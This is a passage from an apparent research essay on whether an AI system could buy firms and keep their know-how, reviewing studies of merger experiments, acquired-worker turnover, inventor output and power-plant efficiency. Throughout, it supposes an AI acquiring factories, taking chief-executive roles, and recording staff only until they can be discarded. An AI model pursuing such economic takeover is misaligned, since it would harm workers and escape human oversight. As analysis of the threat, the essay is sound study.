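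An AI that planned to buy hundreds of firms would have a strong reason to treat workers at the first one well, because it would need workers at the next one to trust it. An AI that expected to need human staff for only a year, as in Kokotajlo's forecast, would have a much weaker reason, and the staff could work this out. It could offer written guarantees or pay people in advance, which Shleifer and Summers expect firms that have lost trust to end up doing, at some cost. But a bonus for staying does not make employees share what they know with colleagues.

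### What bidding does to the price

Even a firm with excellent routines and contented staff can be a bad purchase if the price is too high. *Strategic Factor Markets*, a 1986 paper by Jay Barney, argues that in a perfectly competitive market the price of a resource will roughly equal its value in use. A buyer makes an unusual profit only if its expectations differ from everyone else's and turn out to be right. Studying the market will not help much, because rivals can study it too. Barney thinks a firm is more likely to learn something others don't know by analysing its own skills.

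Barney (1988) applies this to takeovers in *Returns to bidding firms in mergers and acquisitions*. Even when the target fits well with the acquirer's business, the acquirer's shareholders gain only in two cases. In the first, the combination is worth more to them than to other bidders, who either do not know about the extra value or cannot imitate it. In the second, the gains come as a surprise.

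In the example of the machine and its two engineers, the machine is worth 33.3 a year to an ordinary bidder and 50 to an AI company whose system can do Ben's job. If that company bids only against ordinary buyers, it can win by offering a little more than 33.3 and keep up to 16.7. It loses this advantage if another AI company has an equally good system, because the two will push the price up to about 50. The same thing happens if the seller can rent such a system, because the machine is then worth 50 to the seller too.

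Similarly, if raiders need little skill to break implicit contracts, many bidders could do it, so Shleifer and Summers expect the target's shareholders to receive all the gains.

An AI company would have the kind of private information Barney considers useful, since it knows what its unreleased systems can do. But it may not need private information to profit. Adegbesan (2007), in a paper also called *Strategic Factor Markets*, shows that a buyer can profit from a resource whose value everybody knows, provided that the buyer's own resources fit it better than anyone else's. An AI that could use Ben's knowledge in twenty factories would be such a buyer, and it would escape competition from other bidders. However, when two resources are worth more together than apart, the extra value belongs to neither owner, so they have to bargain over it, and a seller such as ASML might hold out for most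 of the gain.

Stock-market data fit these arguments fairly well. *Bidder-Specific Synergies and the Evolution of Acquirer Returns* covers 23,553 acquisitions announced by listed American companies between 1981 and 2017. In the week around the announcement, the acquirer's shares rose by about 1% on average, after adjusting for market movements. Where the target was also listed, its shares rose by about 22%, but acquirers are usually much bigger, so the two rises are not directly comparable in dollars. The average premium for listed targets was 46% over the price four weeks earlier. Acquirers earned more, and got a larger share of the joint gain, when they differed more from the likely second-best buyer. The paper's example of an easily replaced buyer is one that brings only cash. A rich AI company that could offer a target only cash could therefore expect to pay nearly full price.

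All of this evidence shows what investors expected when they heard the news, not whether the acquirers got what they paid for.

### Predictions that records can test

Each theory has different consequences for who leaves, how hard the rest work and what the acquirer pays.

| Theory | Departures | Effort | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property rights | Irreplaceable people stay on better terms; replaceable ones accept less or go | Lower among people who depended on the old boss or expect replacement; higher among those who benefit from the acquirer's assets | The owner's share of the gains, which may be far below the value of the output |
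| Breach of trust | Heavy after hostile bids, especially among older staff whose pay exceeds what they now produce | Lower, as people stop learning skills that only this firm rewards; other firms may suffer too | A premium that comes largely out of the staff's losses |
| Competitive bidding | No prediction | No prediction | Close to full value, unless the acquirer has unusual information or an unusual use for the target |

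Both the property-rights theory and the breach-of-trust theory allow for many departures, so counting departures will not distinguish the two. It helps to know whether the acquirer wanted to keep the people who left. If acquired firms often lose people they were trying hard to retain, and those people's new jobs make less use of their skills, the efficient bargaining in Hart and Moore's model is not happening.

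The timing of any fall in output also helps show its cause. Shading can begin on the day of the announcement, but if people have only stopped learning, output may hold up for years while they use the skills they already have. An AI that needed a factory only briefly would need to worry much more about shading than about people no longer learning.

Share prices alone don't show how a takeover affects workers and towns. Shleifer and Summers describe three imaginary takeovers in which the target's shares rise by 25%. In one, the dismissed workers immediately find equally good jobs. In another, the existing workers lose 30% of their wages. In the third, the new owner closes factories that several small towns depend on.

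## Laboratory and simulated mergers

In real mergers it is hard to tell how much of a fall in output comes from resentment, departures or a breakdown in coordination. Chrysler was the most profitable American carmaker when it merged with Daimler-Benz in 1998, and it began losing money soon afterwards. But it also laid off workers, had disagreements over pay scales and lost key engineers. Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, therefore set up tiny firms in a laboratory, where they could merge two firms and change very little else.

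### Two people and sixteen pictures

Each firm consisted of two students, who had identical sets of 16 pictures of people in offices. In every round the experimenter showed one of them, the manager, eight of the pictures in a particular order. The manager described these aloud, and the other student, the employee, had to pick out the same eight in the same order. Each student earned a dollar for the round, less a third of a cent for every second they took. They played 20 rounds, swapping roles after each one.

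At first the descriptions were long. One pair began by mentioning three people, two computers, some charts, the men's ties and the woman's short blond hair. After several rounds they just said "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". One pair named a picture "Uday Rao", after one of their professors, who looked like a man in it. These names worked very well within the pair that made them but were often useless to anyone else.

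Weber and Camerer then merged the firms in pairs, in 11 sessions. They chose the acquiring firm at random. One of its members became the permanent manager of two employees, the manager's old partner and one student from the acquired firm. The other student from the acquired firm sat out. For another 10 rounds, the manager spoke to both employees at once, though each employee could finish separately.

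| Round | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| First | 249 |
| Tenth | 95 |
| Twentieth, the last before the merger | 48 |
| First after the merger | 130 |
| Fourth after the merger | 80 |
| Sixth to tenth after the merger | 61 |

In all 11 sessions, the merged firm was slower in its first five rounds than the separate firms had been in their last five, although the pictures and the pay formula had not changed. Nobody could earn more by working slowly or by keeping the meaning of a phrase secret, and none of the people still playing had to worry about dismissal. The hard bargaining and broken promises that the economic theories describe can therefore explain little or none of the slowdown. Having two employees instead of one doesn't seem to have slowed the manager much either, since groups of three who worked together from the start in five control sessions were as fast as the pairs.

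### How much came back

The merger undid about two fifths of the improvement the pairs had made over 20 rounds, and most of this loss was temporary. The separate firms had averaged 52 seconds a round in their last five rounds. The merged firms averaged 59 seconds more than that in their first five rounds and 9 seconds more in their next five. Over all ten rounds, the merger added roughly 340 seconds to each employee's time, about as long as six or seven rounds had taken before it.

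After the merger, times hardly fell in the first three rounds, dropped to 80 seconds in the fourth, and, judging from the five-round average, rose to about 94 in the fifth. The final gap of 9 seconds probably understates the lasting damage, because the pairs still seemed to be getting faster when they merged. No pair continued unmerged to round 30 for comparison. However, the merged firm did the work of four people with three. Allowing for the saved wages, Weber and Camerer calculate that it only had to get below 69 seconds to match the old firms, which it did from the sixth round.

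The employee who already knew the manager slowed down almost as much as the newcomer. In the first merged round the newcomers took 146 seconds and the old partners 114. The old partners understood the manager's shorthand, but they had to sit through explanations meant for the newcomers. An AI manager could avoid this by talking to each employee separately, in words that the employee already used. It would first have to learn the acquired pair's shorthand, but a recording of their 20 rounds and a copy of the pictures would probably be enough. The students had not written their shorthand down but could easily have explained it, so it resembles the Xerox technicians' stories more than a swimmer's breathing, and we can learn little from the experiment about skills that people cannot put into words.

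A pair of students is also very different from a factory. Weber and Camerer regard their design as a conservative test, since a firm with thousands of shared conventions should have more trouble than one with 16 picture names. This is a fair argument that the problem is real, but it does not help much in estimating its size. A real firm also has months to sort out misunderstandings, and its staff can ask for a meeting. A couple of the students asked for a few minutes to talk before the merged rounds began. In *Organizational codes in the lab*, an unfinished draft, Camerer and Weber (2003) compare such experiments to the use of fruit flies in genetics, because they are quick to repeat and the researcher can change one thing at a time. But ten rounds of picture-matching don't show whether a chip factory would need a month or five years to recover.

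A more basic problem with applying the experiment to AI takeovers is that it merged two workforces and never tested a change of owner that left the pair working together. A buyer who leaves the target alone doesn't have to combine two sets of picture names, and the evidence on leaving a target alone comes from surveys and case studies. The experiment is most relevant to an AI that wants to merge several firms it has acquired, or to put its own managers in charge of the daily work.

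### Forecasts and blame

Before they knew who would be in the merged firm, the students saw both firms' past times and forecast the average time for the next ten rounds. The student who then sat out could win $10 for coming within 3 seconds of the actual average, or $4 for coming within 20. The average forecast was 69 seconds and the average result was 86. Of 43 forecasts, 33 were too optimistic, so most students underestimated how much trouble another firm's private language would cause, even after spending 20 rounds building their own.

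Participants in that experiment could not refuse to merge, but Feiler and Camerer (2010), in *Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments*, let people choose. Participants again developed a code for pictures, then bid the extra payment they would want for joining a merged group. The two who asked for the least joined. Feiler and Camerer used two bidding procedures, and the bids suggested that participants as a whole judged the cost of merging fairly accurately, although those who joined were too optimistic.

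This can happen even if nobody is biased. Suppose merging really costs each person $5, and ten people's guesses are spread evenly between $3 and $7. The average guess is right, but the two lowest bidders will have guessed little more than $3. Feiler and Camerer call this an organizational winner's curse. The same selection would affect AI companies competing for a factory, because the one that most underestimates the difficulty of running it will tend to offer the highest price. It may also affect the staff, if those who volunteer for a reorganisation are the ones who expect it to be easy.

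When a merged firm did badly, people tended to blame each other. Weber and Camerer asked participants to rate one another's competence on a nine-point scale. Acquired employees rated their old partners 6.7 on average before the merger and their new managers 4.8 after it. Employees of the acquiring firm gave the manager they knew 7.3 and the newcomer 6.2, even though they agreed that the newcomer had the harder job. In one session, a manager kept describing a picture by the coffee mugs in it. The new employee knew it as "cupboard in back" and asked whether there was a cupboard. The manager replied, "I don't know, just look for the coffee mugs!", although looking for the cupboard would have been quicker.

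The ratings come from 11 small groups and some of the differences are not statistically significant, but the mistake could do harm in a real takeover. Weber and Camerer suggest that managers who could dismiss people, and employees who could quit, would do so too quickly because they would not foresee how much easier the work gets with practice. An AI could make the same mistake if it ranked staff by their output in the first weeks, since the newcomers in the experiment were as fast as the manager's old partners by the fourth merged round.

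### New teams and new pay

Real mergers usually change people's pay as well as who they work with. Montmarquette, Rullière and colleagues (2002), in *Redesigning Teams and Incentives*, tried to separate the two effects with 36 managers of a drug company recently formed by the merger of a French firm and a German one. Half of the managers came from each firm.

The managers had one minute to uncover each hidden curve on a screen, moving from left to right. A manager's score was the height reached. Ordinary steps carried no penalty but were too slow to reach the top in time, and each double step carried a penalty of 0.4 points. The managers worked in anonymous teams of three. Each could earn a fixed wage for reaching a modest height, and a team bonus if the three scores together were high enough, so a manager could do little and still get the bonus if the other two scored well.

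For ten periods, managers worked only with people from their old firm, under a simplified version of its pay scheme. Only one of the two schemes included a bonus for individual performance. Everyone then moved to a common scheme that included this bonus, and the most a person could earn in a period rose from 100 points to 120. In two sessions, with 24 managers, the new teams could mix people from both firms. In the third, with 12 managers, teams still came from a single firm.

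Under the new scheme, scores rose by almost 12 points on a scale of 0 to 100. In the sessions that mixed the teams, managers whose old scheme had no individual bonus spent 8.4 points less on double steps than in the unmixed session, while managers from the other firm spent 6.2 points more. The first group's scores may also have fallen, but that result is statistically weak.

Better pay probably raised effort, but some people became less willing to spend their own points once their team might include outsiders. The rise in scores could be due as much to the larger sums as to the design of the scheme, and 12 people is a small comparison group. Also, only managers in the mixed sessions learned how the two groups' old pay schemes had differed, and they were not told that the groups were the two old firms. They may have been reacting to the difference in pay and not to the other firm's habits.

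Montmarquette, Rullière and colleagues (2004) repeated the experiment with students. The managers cared more about performance and the students more about keeping costs down, but the researchers describe this as a difference in strategy rather than in substance. That makes experiments that use only students slightly more credible. The researchers also suggest that the old pay schemes had attracted different kinds of people to the two firms. If that is right, an AI that gave all its acquired firms the same contract would still not get the same behaviour from them.

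### Whose habits win

In Weber and Camerer's design, the acquiring firm always supplied two of the three people, including the manager. *Who's acquiring whom?* (Oh, Peters and Johnston, 2014) varied how many employees came from each side and again found both learning and conflict. *Size effect and merger dominance in salesforce integration* (Oh, 2020) tested whether the larger group dominates a combined sales team even when it is less competent. Unequal numbers did produce dominance and affected the team's performance. A human acquirer with a large staff therefore risks having its people dominate a small target that knows more than they do. An AI that brought no staff would not outnumber anyone, but it is hard to say how people would respond to a hundred AI copies on the same team.

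An AI might instead create a new vocabulary for everyone. Camerer and Weber compared groups in which one founder named all the pictures with groups whose members took turns. The groups with a founder earned more, probably because one person's names are more consistent and easier to remember. But their members were less satisfied, and in a follow-up experiment they contributed less to a common fund. Camerer and Weber call this result tentative. If the result holds up, an AI that imposed its own terms might get faster work but less voluntary help. Camerer and Weber also found that groups with a strong shared code did worse in new situations, which fits Nelson and Winter's view that redirecting a firm is harder than keeping it going.

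### Simulating the staff of a merged firm

Simulations let researchers study hundreds of people over several years, which is hard to do in a laboratory. Glenn Carroll of Stanford and J. Richard Harrison of the University of Texas at Dallas modelled a merged firm as a population that people join and leave. According to LaPlante (2006), the model includes the firms' growth, how selectively they hire, how strongly managers and colleagues press people to adapt, how many people leave, and how far alienation drives out those who don't fit in.

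Careful hiring, pressure from management, and alienation had the strongest influence on whether the two cultures merged. Integration was faster when the acquirer was much larger than the target. Shrinking firms integrated faster than growing ones, presumably because a growing firm keeps adding people who have yet to adapt. Firms of constant size recovered their culture fastest.

The result about alienation seems to recommend making misfits uncomfortable until they resign, but Carroll cautions that it depends on the assumptions of a theoretical model and that other methods might be more attractive. The model has a further problem for a buyer who wants know-how, because it measures success by how far the staff come to share a culture, and none of the parts that LaPlante lists represents what a departing worker knew. If the only engineer who understands a machine dislikes the new owner and leaves,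 the simulated firm becomes better integrated.

Two other simulations suggest that the number of employees is a poor guide to how hard a merger will be. *Computationally modeling the effect of organizational complexity on post-merger integration* (2009) found that performance after a merger depended on how complex the two organisations had been beforehand, and only marginally on their size. In *The meso-unit theory of post-merger integration* (2018), the number of separate work units delayed integration more than the number of people did. An AI might therefore find it easier to merge two large call centres than two much smaller engineering firms with dozens of specialised teams, although the engineering firms are more likely to have know-how worth buying.

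## Employment and patent records: who leaves, and what those who stay produce

A takeover gives many employees of a real firm a reason to resign, which the students in Weber and Camerer's merged firms could not do. Payroll and patent records cover hundreds of thousands of people, so they show fairly well how many leave and give some idea of how productive the others remain.

### Acquired workers and ordinary hires

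In *Organizational Mismatch* (2020), J. Daniel Kim used US Census records to follow about 230,000 people who worked for high-tech startups acquired between 1990 and 2011. The 3,700 startups were all less than ten years old and had an average of 150 employees. Firms this young have little besides their staff's skills, so most acquirers presumably wanted the staff to stay.

Because anyone in a new job is fairly likely to leave it, Kim compared the acquired workers with people the same acquirer had hired in the ordinary way in the same year, and who were similar in earnings, age and gender. Everyone in both groups had held a job before. He excluded the founders and others who had been at the startup since its first quarter, because they may have had a say in the sale. He also excluded the roughly 10% of acquired workers who stayed with the acquirer for less than two quarters.

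| Share gone by | Ordinary hires | Acquired workers | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 11% | 33% | 22 |
| Year 2 | 35% | 49% | 14 |
| Year 3 | 52% | 61% | 9 |

The rates for acquired workers are the rate among comparable hires plus Kim's estimated gap. Without the matching, the first-year departure rates were 34% for acquired workers and 12% for other hires. An earlier version of the study gave 33% and 12%, as Somers reported for MIT in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*. Kim counts people as gone by year one if the acquirer paid them nothing in the calendar year after the purchase, so they had stayed less than twelve months.

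The gap narrows after the first year because ordinary hires then leave at a slightly higher rate than acquired workers. Among those who stayed through the first year, about 24% of acquired workers left in the second, compared with 27% of ordinary hires. In the third year the rates were 24% and 26%. All of the excess turnover among acquired workers therefore comes in the first year, after which an acquirer can expect them to leave at roughly the same rate as its own recruits.

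New recruits are a generous standard of comparison, though. To learn what a takeover does to a routine, one would like to know how many of the same people would have left under the old owner, and people who are settled in a job usually leave less often than people who have just started one. The true effect of the takeover could be larger than the gap in the table. (It could also be smaller, as some of these startups would have failed if nobody had bought them.)

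Census records do not distinguish resignations from dismissals, but Kim has two indirect reasons to think that many of the departures were resignations. Acquired workers who left were about as likely to become unemployed as ordinary hires who left. Startups with patents also lost people at the same rate as startups without them, whereas they would probably have lost more if acquirers had been buying startups for their patents and dismissing the staff. Kim told Knowledge at Wharton that acquirers usually try to keep employees by giving them stock over three or four years, but that people leave anyway.

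### What makes people more likely to leave

Kim's explanation is that acquired workers did not choose their new employer. One of his examples is an online fashion startup whose staff learned one day that Walmart was buying it and that they would have to move to Arkansas. Amazon had also been in the discussions, and some of the staff might have been much happier working there.

To test this, Kim scored how entrepreneurial each company was, based on how many of its former employees had moved to other young firms. When the startup scored higher than its acquirer, the first-year gap between acquired workers and ordinary hires was 25 points. Otherwise, it was 17 points and shrank to 4 by the third year. A similar mismatch made almost no difference to ordinary hires, who had known what they were joining. This supports his explanation, but a good match prevents only some of the early departures,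 since a 17-point gap remained in the first year.

Kim also told Knowledge at Wharton that the effect is stronger for the very best employees. Being acquired does raise departures more among top earners, but they are still slightly more likely to stay than their lower-paid colleagues. Normally, people in the top quarter of the acquirer's pay scale are less likely to leave than others, by 4 percentage points over three years. Among acquired workers, the difference is 1.5 points. It narrows only from the second year, perhaps because people wait for the first instalment of their stock. Pay is also an imperfect guide to who matters for a routine. The Xerox technicians who worked out the E053 fault, for example, were probably nowhere near the top quarter.

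About half of the purchases were by companies that bought several startups. With practice, these companies got better at keeping the staff, though not at avoiding badly matched startups. Each earlier purchase reduced three-year departures from mismatched startups by about one percentage point, enough to cancel the effect of the mismatch after four to six purchases. An AI could probably carry lessons from one takeover to the next more reliably than a human acquisitions department, whose own members also leave.

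Kim's *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (2024), the published version of the study, reports a smaller gap in three cases: when the workers had been at the startup longer, when the founders stayed, and when the acquirer kept the startup as a separate unit. Kim interprets this to mean that people are worth more alongside the colleagues and equipment they are used to, and stay when the acquirer preserves that combination. This is close to saying that people stay where their routines survive. But acquirers decide which startups to keep separate, and they may leave alone the ones already running smoothly. Founders may likewise stay at startups that are doing well.

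*Acqui-hires* (Boyacıoğlu, Özdemir and Karim, 2024) studied purchases of startups made for their people rather than their product. Acquirers tended to move the whole team into an existing unit and give the founder a high position when the startup's know-how was disruptive, and to disperse the team when it was not. Founders were more likely to leave early if the way the acquirer treated the team did not suit the team's kind of know-how. An acquirer can therefore keep a team together without keeping the firm separate.

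Kim's *Hiring through Startup Acquisitions* (2018) reports that acquired workers who left were more likely to start companies, many of which looked like competitive threats to the acquirer. In Recruiting News Network's *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (2024), Kim gives the example of Hybritech, a San Diego biotechnology startup that the drug company Lilly bought in 1986 to enter the market for diagnostic tests. Most of Hybritech's senior managers soon left because of a clash of cultures, and several founded startups nearby, some of which competed with Lilly. In *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, Kim suggests that employees may pursue their ideas elsewhere because the new owner gives those ideas low priority. An AI that bought a firm to keep its know-how from a competitor could therefore spread that know-how instead.

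### Departing executives

The departures of Hybritech's managers were typical. Walsh (1988), in *Top management turnover following mergers and acquisitions*, followed the top managers of acquired companies for five years. They left at a rate well above normal, and the most senior and visible ones tended to go first. It made no difference whether the two companies were in related businesses.

Executives also keep leaving for years after an acquisition. *VCU study* (VCU News, 2008) reports that acquired companies lost 21% of their executives each year for at least ten years, more than double the normal rate. *Keeping the Right People* (MIT Sloan Management Review) cites studies in which more than half of the top executives had left within three years and more than three quarters within five. The two sets of figures roughly agree, since a steady loss of 21% a year would remove about half in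 three years and 69% in five. Some executives leave because the new owners, who often reason that a well-managed firm would not have become a target, install their own people. Other managers leave because they feel marginalised, even when their jobs are safe.

Whether departures harm the acquired firm seems to depend on who leaves. Cannella and Hambrick's *Effects of executive departures on the performance of acquired firms* (1993) examined 96 acquisitions from 1980 to 1984 and found that firms performed worse after losing executives, and worst after losing the highest-ranking ones. Acquired firms did better if the acquirer gave at least one of their executives a place in the combined company's top team. Causation may partly run the other way, because executives who see trouble coming have a reason to leave before it arrives.

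Later work complicates the result about chief executives. *Gone With the Wind*, a meta-analysis of 112 studies, found that turnover among chief executives and turnover in the top management team have opposite effects on performance after an acquisition. *The Effect Of CEO Departure On Target Firms' Post-Takeover Performance* (Demirtas and Simsir, 2015) found that firms that stayed on the stock market after someone bought a majority stake had better operating performance when the chief executive left. If that pattern is general, the damage comes from losing the managers just below the chief executive. This would make some sense in Nelson and Winter's terms, since those managers are closer to the daily work and know more of the unwritten understandings. It would also suit an AI, which would probably want the chief executive's job for itself and could leave the other managers in place.

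### Five people and one routine

Individual departure rates can understate the risk to a routine. Suppose a routine needs five particular people, each of whom decides independently whether to leave. If each has a 33% chance of leaving within the year, as in the first year after a startup acquisition, the chance that all five stay is 0.67⁵, or about 13.5%. If each has a 12% chance of leaving, as an ordinary hire does, it is 0.88⁵, or about 53%.

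Even at the ordinary rate of resignation, a routine that stopped whenever anyone left would have only about an even chance of surviving each year. Firms keep going because they replace people and those who remain can teach the replacements. The table gives the chance that a routine survives the year if it can absorb some departures.

| Departures the routine can absorb | 33% leave | 12% leave |
|---|---|---|
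| None | 13.5% | 53% |
| One | 47% | 89% |
| Two | 80% | 99% |

Whether a firm can absorb a single departure makes a large difference in both columns. A firm where two people know each job is much safer to buy than one where everybody is irreplaceable, even if the second has better people.

Departures are not independent in practice. Some takeovers upset nearly everybody and others hardly anyone. Suppose that in half of acquired firms each person has a 13% chance of leaving, and in the other half a 53% chance. The average is still 33%, but the chance that all five stay rises from 13.5% to about 26%, because almost all the intact teams are in the firms with the lower departure rate. In the other firms, several people are likely to leave at once, with few colleagues left to train their successors. An AI that could buy any of several similar firms might do better than the average by buying more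 than one and keeping those where people stayed.

How quickly replacements learn also matters. If a newcomer needs six months to learn the job, learners will hold on average about 0.8 of the five posts when 33% of staff leave each year, and 0.3 when 12% leave. A team can usually manage with one learner, but two or three at once may leave nobody free to teach them. Creative teams may be especially hard to rebuild. Kim cites research on founding teams and teams of inventors in which the unexpected loss of one member led to a large and lasting decline in what the others achieved.

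An AI could reduce the risk by recording the work of all five from the first day, so that it needed each of them only until it had learned their part. It could also pay them much more than usual to stay. But it would first have to identify them, and in a firm whose routines nobody fully understands, it might not learn who they were until one of them left.

### What happens to inventors

Patent records give some indication of how productive people are. Each application names the inventors and normally the firm that employed them, so a researcher can follow a person from firm to firm and count their applications at each. Patents measure invention, so these studies cover research laboratories rather than production.

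*The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (Verginer, Parisi and colleagues, 2023) cites Ranft and Lord's (2000) survey of 89 firms, in which an average of 22.7% of research staff left after an acquisition. Senior executives were more likely to leave, but the firms considered researchers the most important group to keep.

*The impact of biotech acquisitions on inventor productivity* (Verginer and Riccaboni, 2025), the final version of that biotechnology study, covers 15,318 inventors at firms bought in 1,375 deals between 1990 and 2010. It uses difference-in-differences, comparing the change in inventors' records after a takeover with the change over the same years among inventors whose firms had not yet been bought. Because the comparison firms were all bought later, they should resemble the acquired firms more closely than firms that never attracted a buyer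 would. The two groups followed similar trends before the deals.

Over the five years after an acquisition, inventors were 13.5 percentage points more likely to have left and 6.3 points more likely to have stopped patenting. They also filed about 13% fewer patents. The fall was larger, about 30%, when Verginer and Riccaboni weighted each patent by the number of later patents that cited it, a rough measure of importance. They report this fall as 35%, but that figure is a change in logarithms. Output stopped falling after about three years, but had not clearly recovered by the fifth.

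These departures are less certain than those Kim reports, because Verginer and Riccaboni count inventors as having left once their names no longer appear on the merged firm's patents. An inventor who became a manager, or who worked for years on something that failed, would be counted as having left, just like one who resigned.

*Acquisitions, inventors’ turnover, and innovation* (Ornaghi and Cassi, 2026) reaches similar conclusions about the pharmaceutical industry, based on 513 acquisitions between 1988 and 2015. Inventors at acquired firms were 7.6 to 17.5 percentage points more likely to stop patenting than inventors elsewhere, and 12.2 to 18.9 percentage points more likely to move to another company. Ornaghi and Cassi then matched them with inventors who had the same record up to that point but whose firms were not involved in a merger, and compared what each group produced over the next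 five years.

| Inventors at acquired firms | Their patents | Patents of matched inventors |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to another company | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Stayed | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Stayed, with no joint patents with the acquirer's inventors | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Stayed, with joint patents | 4.4 | 4.5 |

Ornaghi and Cassi put the loss of output among inventors who stayed at 11%, but they divide it by ten years of output, five of them before the takeover. As a share of output in the five years after the takeover, the loss is 23% for inventors who stayed and about 59% for those who moved.

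The most productive fifth of inventors were normally about 18 percentage points less likely than others to stop patenting, but a takeover eliminated this difference. Ornaghi and Cassi conclude that acquirers do not manage to limit their losses to less productive researchers.

*Acquisition Integration and Productivity Losses in the Technical Core* (Paruchuri, Nerkar and Hambrick, 2006) studied 3,933 inventors at acquired pharmaceutical firms. Integration generally reduced their output, especially among those who lost the most social status and became less central in the combined company. Someone whom everyone consulted in a small laboratory may be one of many specialists in a large one. This hurts their pride and also disrupts the exchange of questions and answers that a routine consists of. An AI owner that kept the laboratory intact might spare people a new hierarchy of human colleagues,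 but it might lower everyone's standing if it was visibly better than all of them at the work.

Acquired semiconductor firms, which are closer to the ASML case, show the same kind of loss. Verginer and Riccaboni report that Kapoor and Lim (2007) found a lasting fall in the output of these firms' inventors. In that industry and others, inventors produced most when the two firms' technologies were fairly well aligned, while very similar or very different technologies could cause problems.

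### Who keeps up their output

In the biotechnology study, output fell less for experienced inventors who stayed than for newer ones. Verginer and Riccaboni's estimates imply that citation-weighted output fell by roughly 45% for an inventor two years after their first patent, but by only about 13% for one twenty years after. One explanation is that an acquirer can judge experienced inventors by their long records, and so gives them the resources to carry on. A young inventor with a good idea has to convince new managers who have little evidence to judge by. An AI that could assess the idea itself might do better here than a human acquirer.

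Inventors who had patented only for the target were less likely to leave than others. But the citation-weighted output of those who stayed fell by roughly 39%, compared with 25% for inventors who had patented only for other firms in the previous five years. This is a problem for a buyer that wants the target's routines, because people who have worked mainly within one firm are the most likely to depend on its particular ways of working. The buyer could therefore retain many of these inventors and still lose much of their output.

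Inventors whose fields overlapped strongly with the acquirer's remained the most productive group. Verginer and Riccaboni estimate that this group's citation-weighted output nevertheless fell by about 37% from its earlier level, a larger fall than among inventors with no overlap, although they describe the group as having become more productive. An acquirer who understands the target's field may find it easier to keep good people, but that understanding does not seem to have protected their output.

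In the pharmaceutical study, only the inventors who filed joint patents with the acquirer's staff kept up with their matched inventors. They were slightly behind after three years and had caught up after five. This seems to favour integration, while Kim's result about separate units favours leaving the startup alone. Both could be right if separation keeps people from resigning and joint work makes those who stay more productive. But collaboration may have helped less than the table suggests, because the inventors who collaborated had been more productive beforehand (4.6 patents in five years, against 3.3 for the others), and someone who files many patents has more chances to file a joint one.

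Results for the people who left are mixed. Pharmaceutical inventors who moved did badly, but in biotechnology, output fell less among those who left than among those who stayed. Ornaghi and Cassi cite a study by Arnold and colleagues (2023) in which workers displaced by acquisitions lost about 4% of their income because their new jobs suited them less. The pharmaceutical and income results are hard to reconcile with the efficient bargaining in Hart and Moore's model and fit Shleifer and Summers's account better.

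But some of the losses were deliberate. After Glaxo bought Wellcome, it closed Wellcome's main British research site, which had 1,500 scientists and other staff. Ornaghi and Cassi also cite an estimate that 5 to 7% of drug-company acquisitions are made only to stop the target's research. Such cases make takeovers look worse than they might be for an owner who wants to keep the know-how. They probably don't explain all the losses, since in two earlier studies of large pharmaceutical mergers, patents fell by more than research spending did.

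### From startups and laboratories to factories

A chip factory's staff should be easier to keep than a startup's. Many of the people in Kim's study had chosen to work for a small, young firm before a large, old one acquired it. A factory technician who already works for a large company would notice less change, and may have no other employer nearby who needs the same skills. But a factory may have hundreds of routines that depend on one another, so losing even a smaller share of its staff could cause serious problems.

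Output is harder to compare, because patents are granted for new inventions, while a factory mostly tries to do the same thing well every day. In Nelson and Winter's terms, a fall in patents is better evidence about redirecting a firm than about keeping it going. A laboratory could file fewer patents because its new owner had told it to concentrate on finishing existing products, even if all its routines still worked. Even within drug companies, patents mostly record the early search for promising compounds and provide little information about the clinical trials that follow.

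Acquirers may also tend to buy firms that are already in difficulty, in which case some of the departures would have happened without a takeover. Verginer and Riccaboni's use of future targets deals with part of this problem. Ornaghi and Cassi tried to address it by controlling for each firm's sales and profits, and got similar results, but they could do this for only about a quarter of their observations. They also cannot be sure whether an inventor left before or after the takeover, because inventors appear in the data only when they file patents. Someone who patented for the target in one year and for a rival three years later may have moved before the takeover.

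Studies of broader groups find smaller effects. Ornaghi and Cassi cite Gehrke and colleagues (2021), who found that worker turnover at German companies rose by 7.6% after mergers and acquisitions, and Wang (2024), who found that the departure rate of inventors in many industries rose by just under 6 percentage points. They cite Hussinger (2007), who found that key inventors were more likely to stay, as one of the few exceptions. If a takeover added 6 points to an ordinary departure rate of 12%, the chance of keeping all five people in the example for a year would be about 37%. That is lower than the 53% for ordinary hires, but nearly three times the chance at the startup departure rate.

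## Factory and clinic output before and after a change of owner

In the industries that economists have measured most closely, factories usually get at least as much out of their fuel, machines and staff after a takeover as before, and some get considerably more. Inventors file fewer patents after a takeover, but the factory results suggest that takeovers do not damage routines in general.

### Power plants

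The most detailed evidence comes from *Do Mergers and Acquisitions Improve Efficiency?* (Demirer and Karaduman, 2024), which covers 505 deals between 2000 and 2023. In these deals, 2,048 American fossil-fuel generators changed owner a total of 3,515 times. Fuel makes up 79% of operating costs, and operators of nearly all such generators have to record fuel use and output every hour. Fuel efficiency is the electricity a generator produces divided by the heat content of the fuel it burns. Because this is a physical measure, an owner who merely charges more for electricity does not appear more efficient.

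Demirer and Karaduman compared acquired generators with generators that were never acquired or had not yet been acquired. They accounted for the weather, pollution controls, and trends among generators of the same age, fuel, size and state. The table shows how efficiency changed from its level two years before the sale.

| Type of deal | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.6% | +2.0% | +2.0% |
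| Direct owner and parent company both change | +1.5% | +3.9% | +4.9% |
| Only the parent company changes | −1.0% | −0.3% | −0.8% |

A power plant usually belongs to a subsidiary of a larger company. Sometimes a buyer takes only the plant and puts it under a subsidiary of its own. In other deals, it buys the whole subsidiary, which continues to run the plant. The subsidiary controls operations and staff, while the parent company appoints directors, approves large investments and sets targets.

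Demirer and Karaduman's estimate of the average gain has changed between versions of their study. It was 4% in a draft from January 2023 and 5% in a version from a year later. The latest version gives 2%, and 5% only where the direct owner changes. Even 2% is not trivial, since a generator that isn't sold improves by only about 0.3% a year.

The gains began about five months after the purchase and levelled off after eighteen. The monthly estimates show no clear fall between the purchase and the first gains, whereas Weber and Camerer's merged student firms slowed down at once. However, the students had to combine two private vocabularies, while most of a power plant's operators presumably kept working with the same colleagues.

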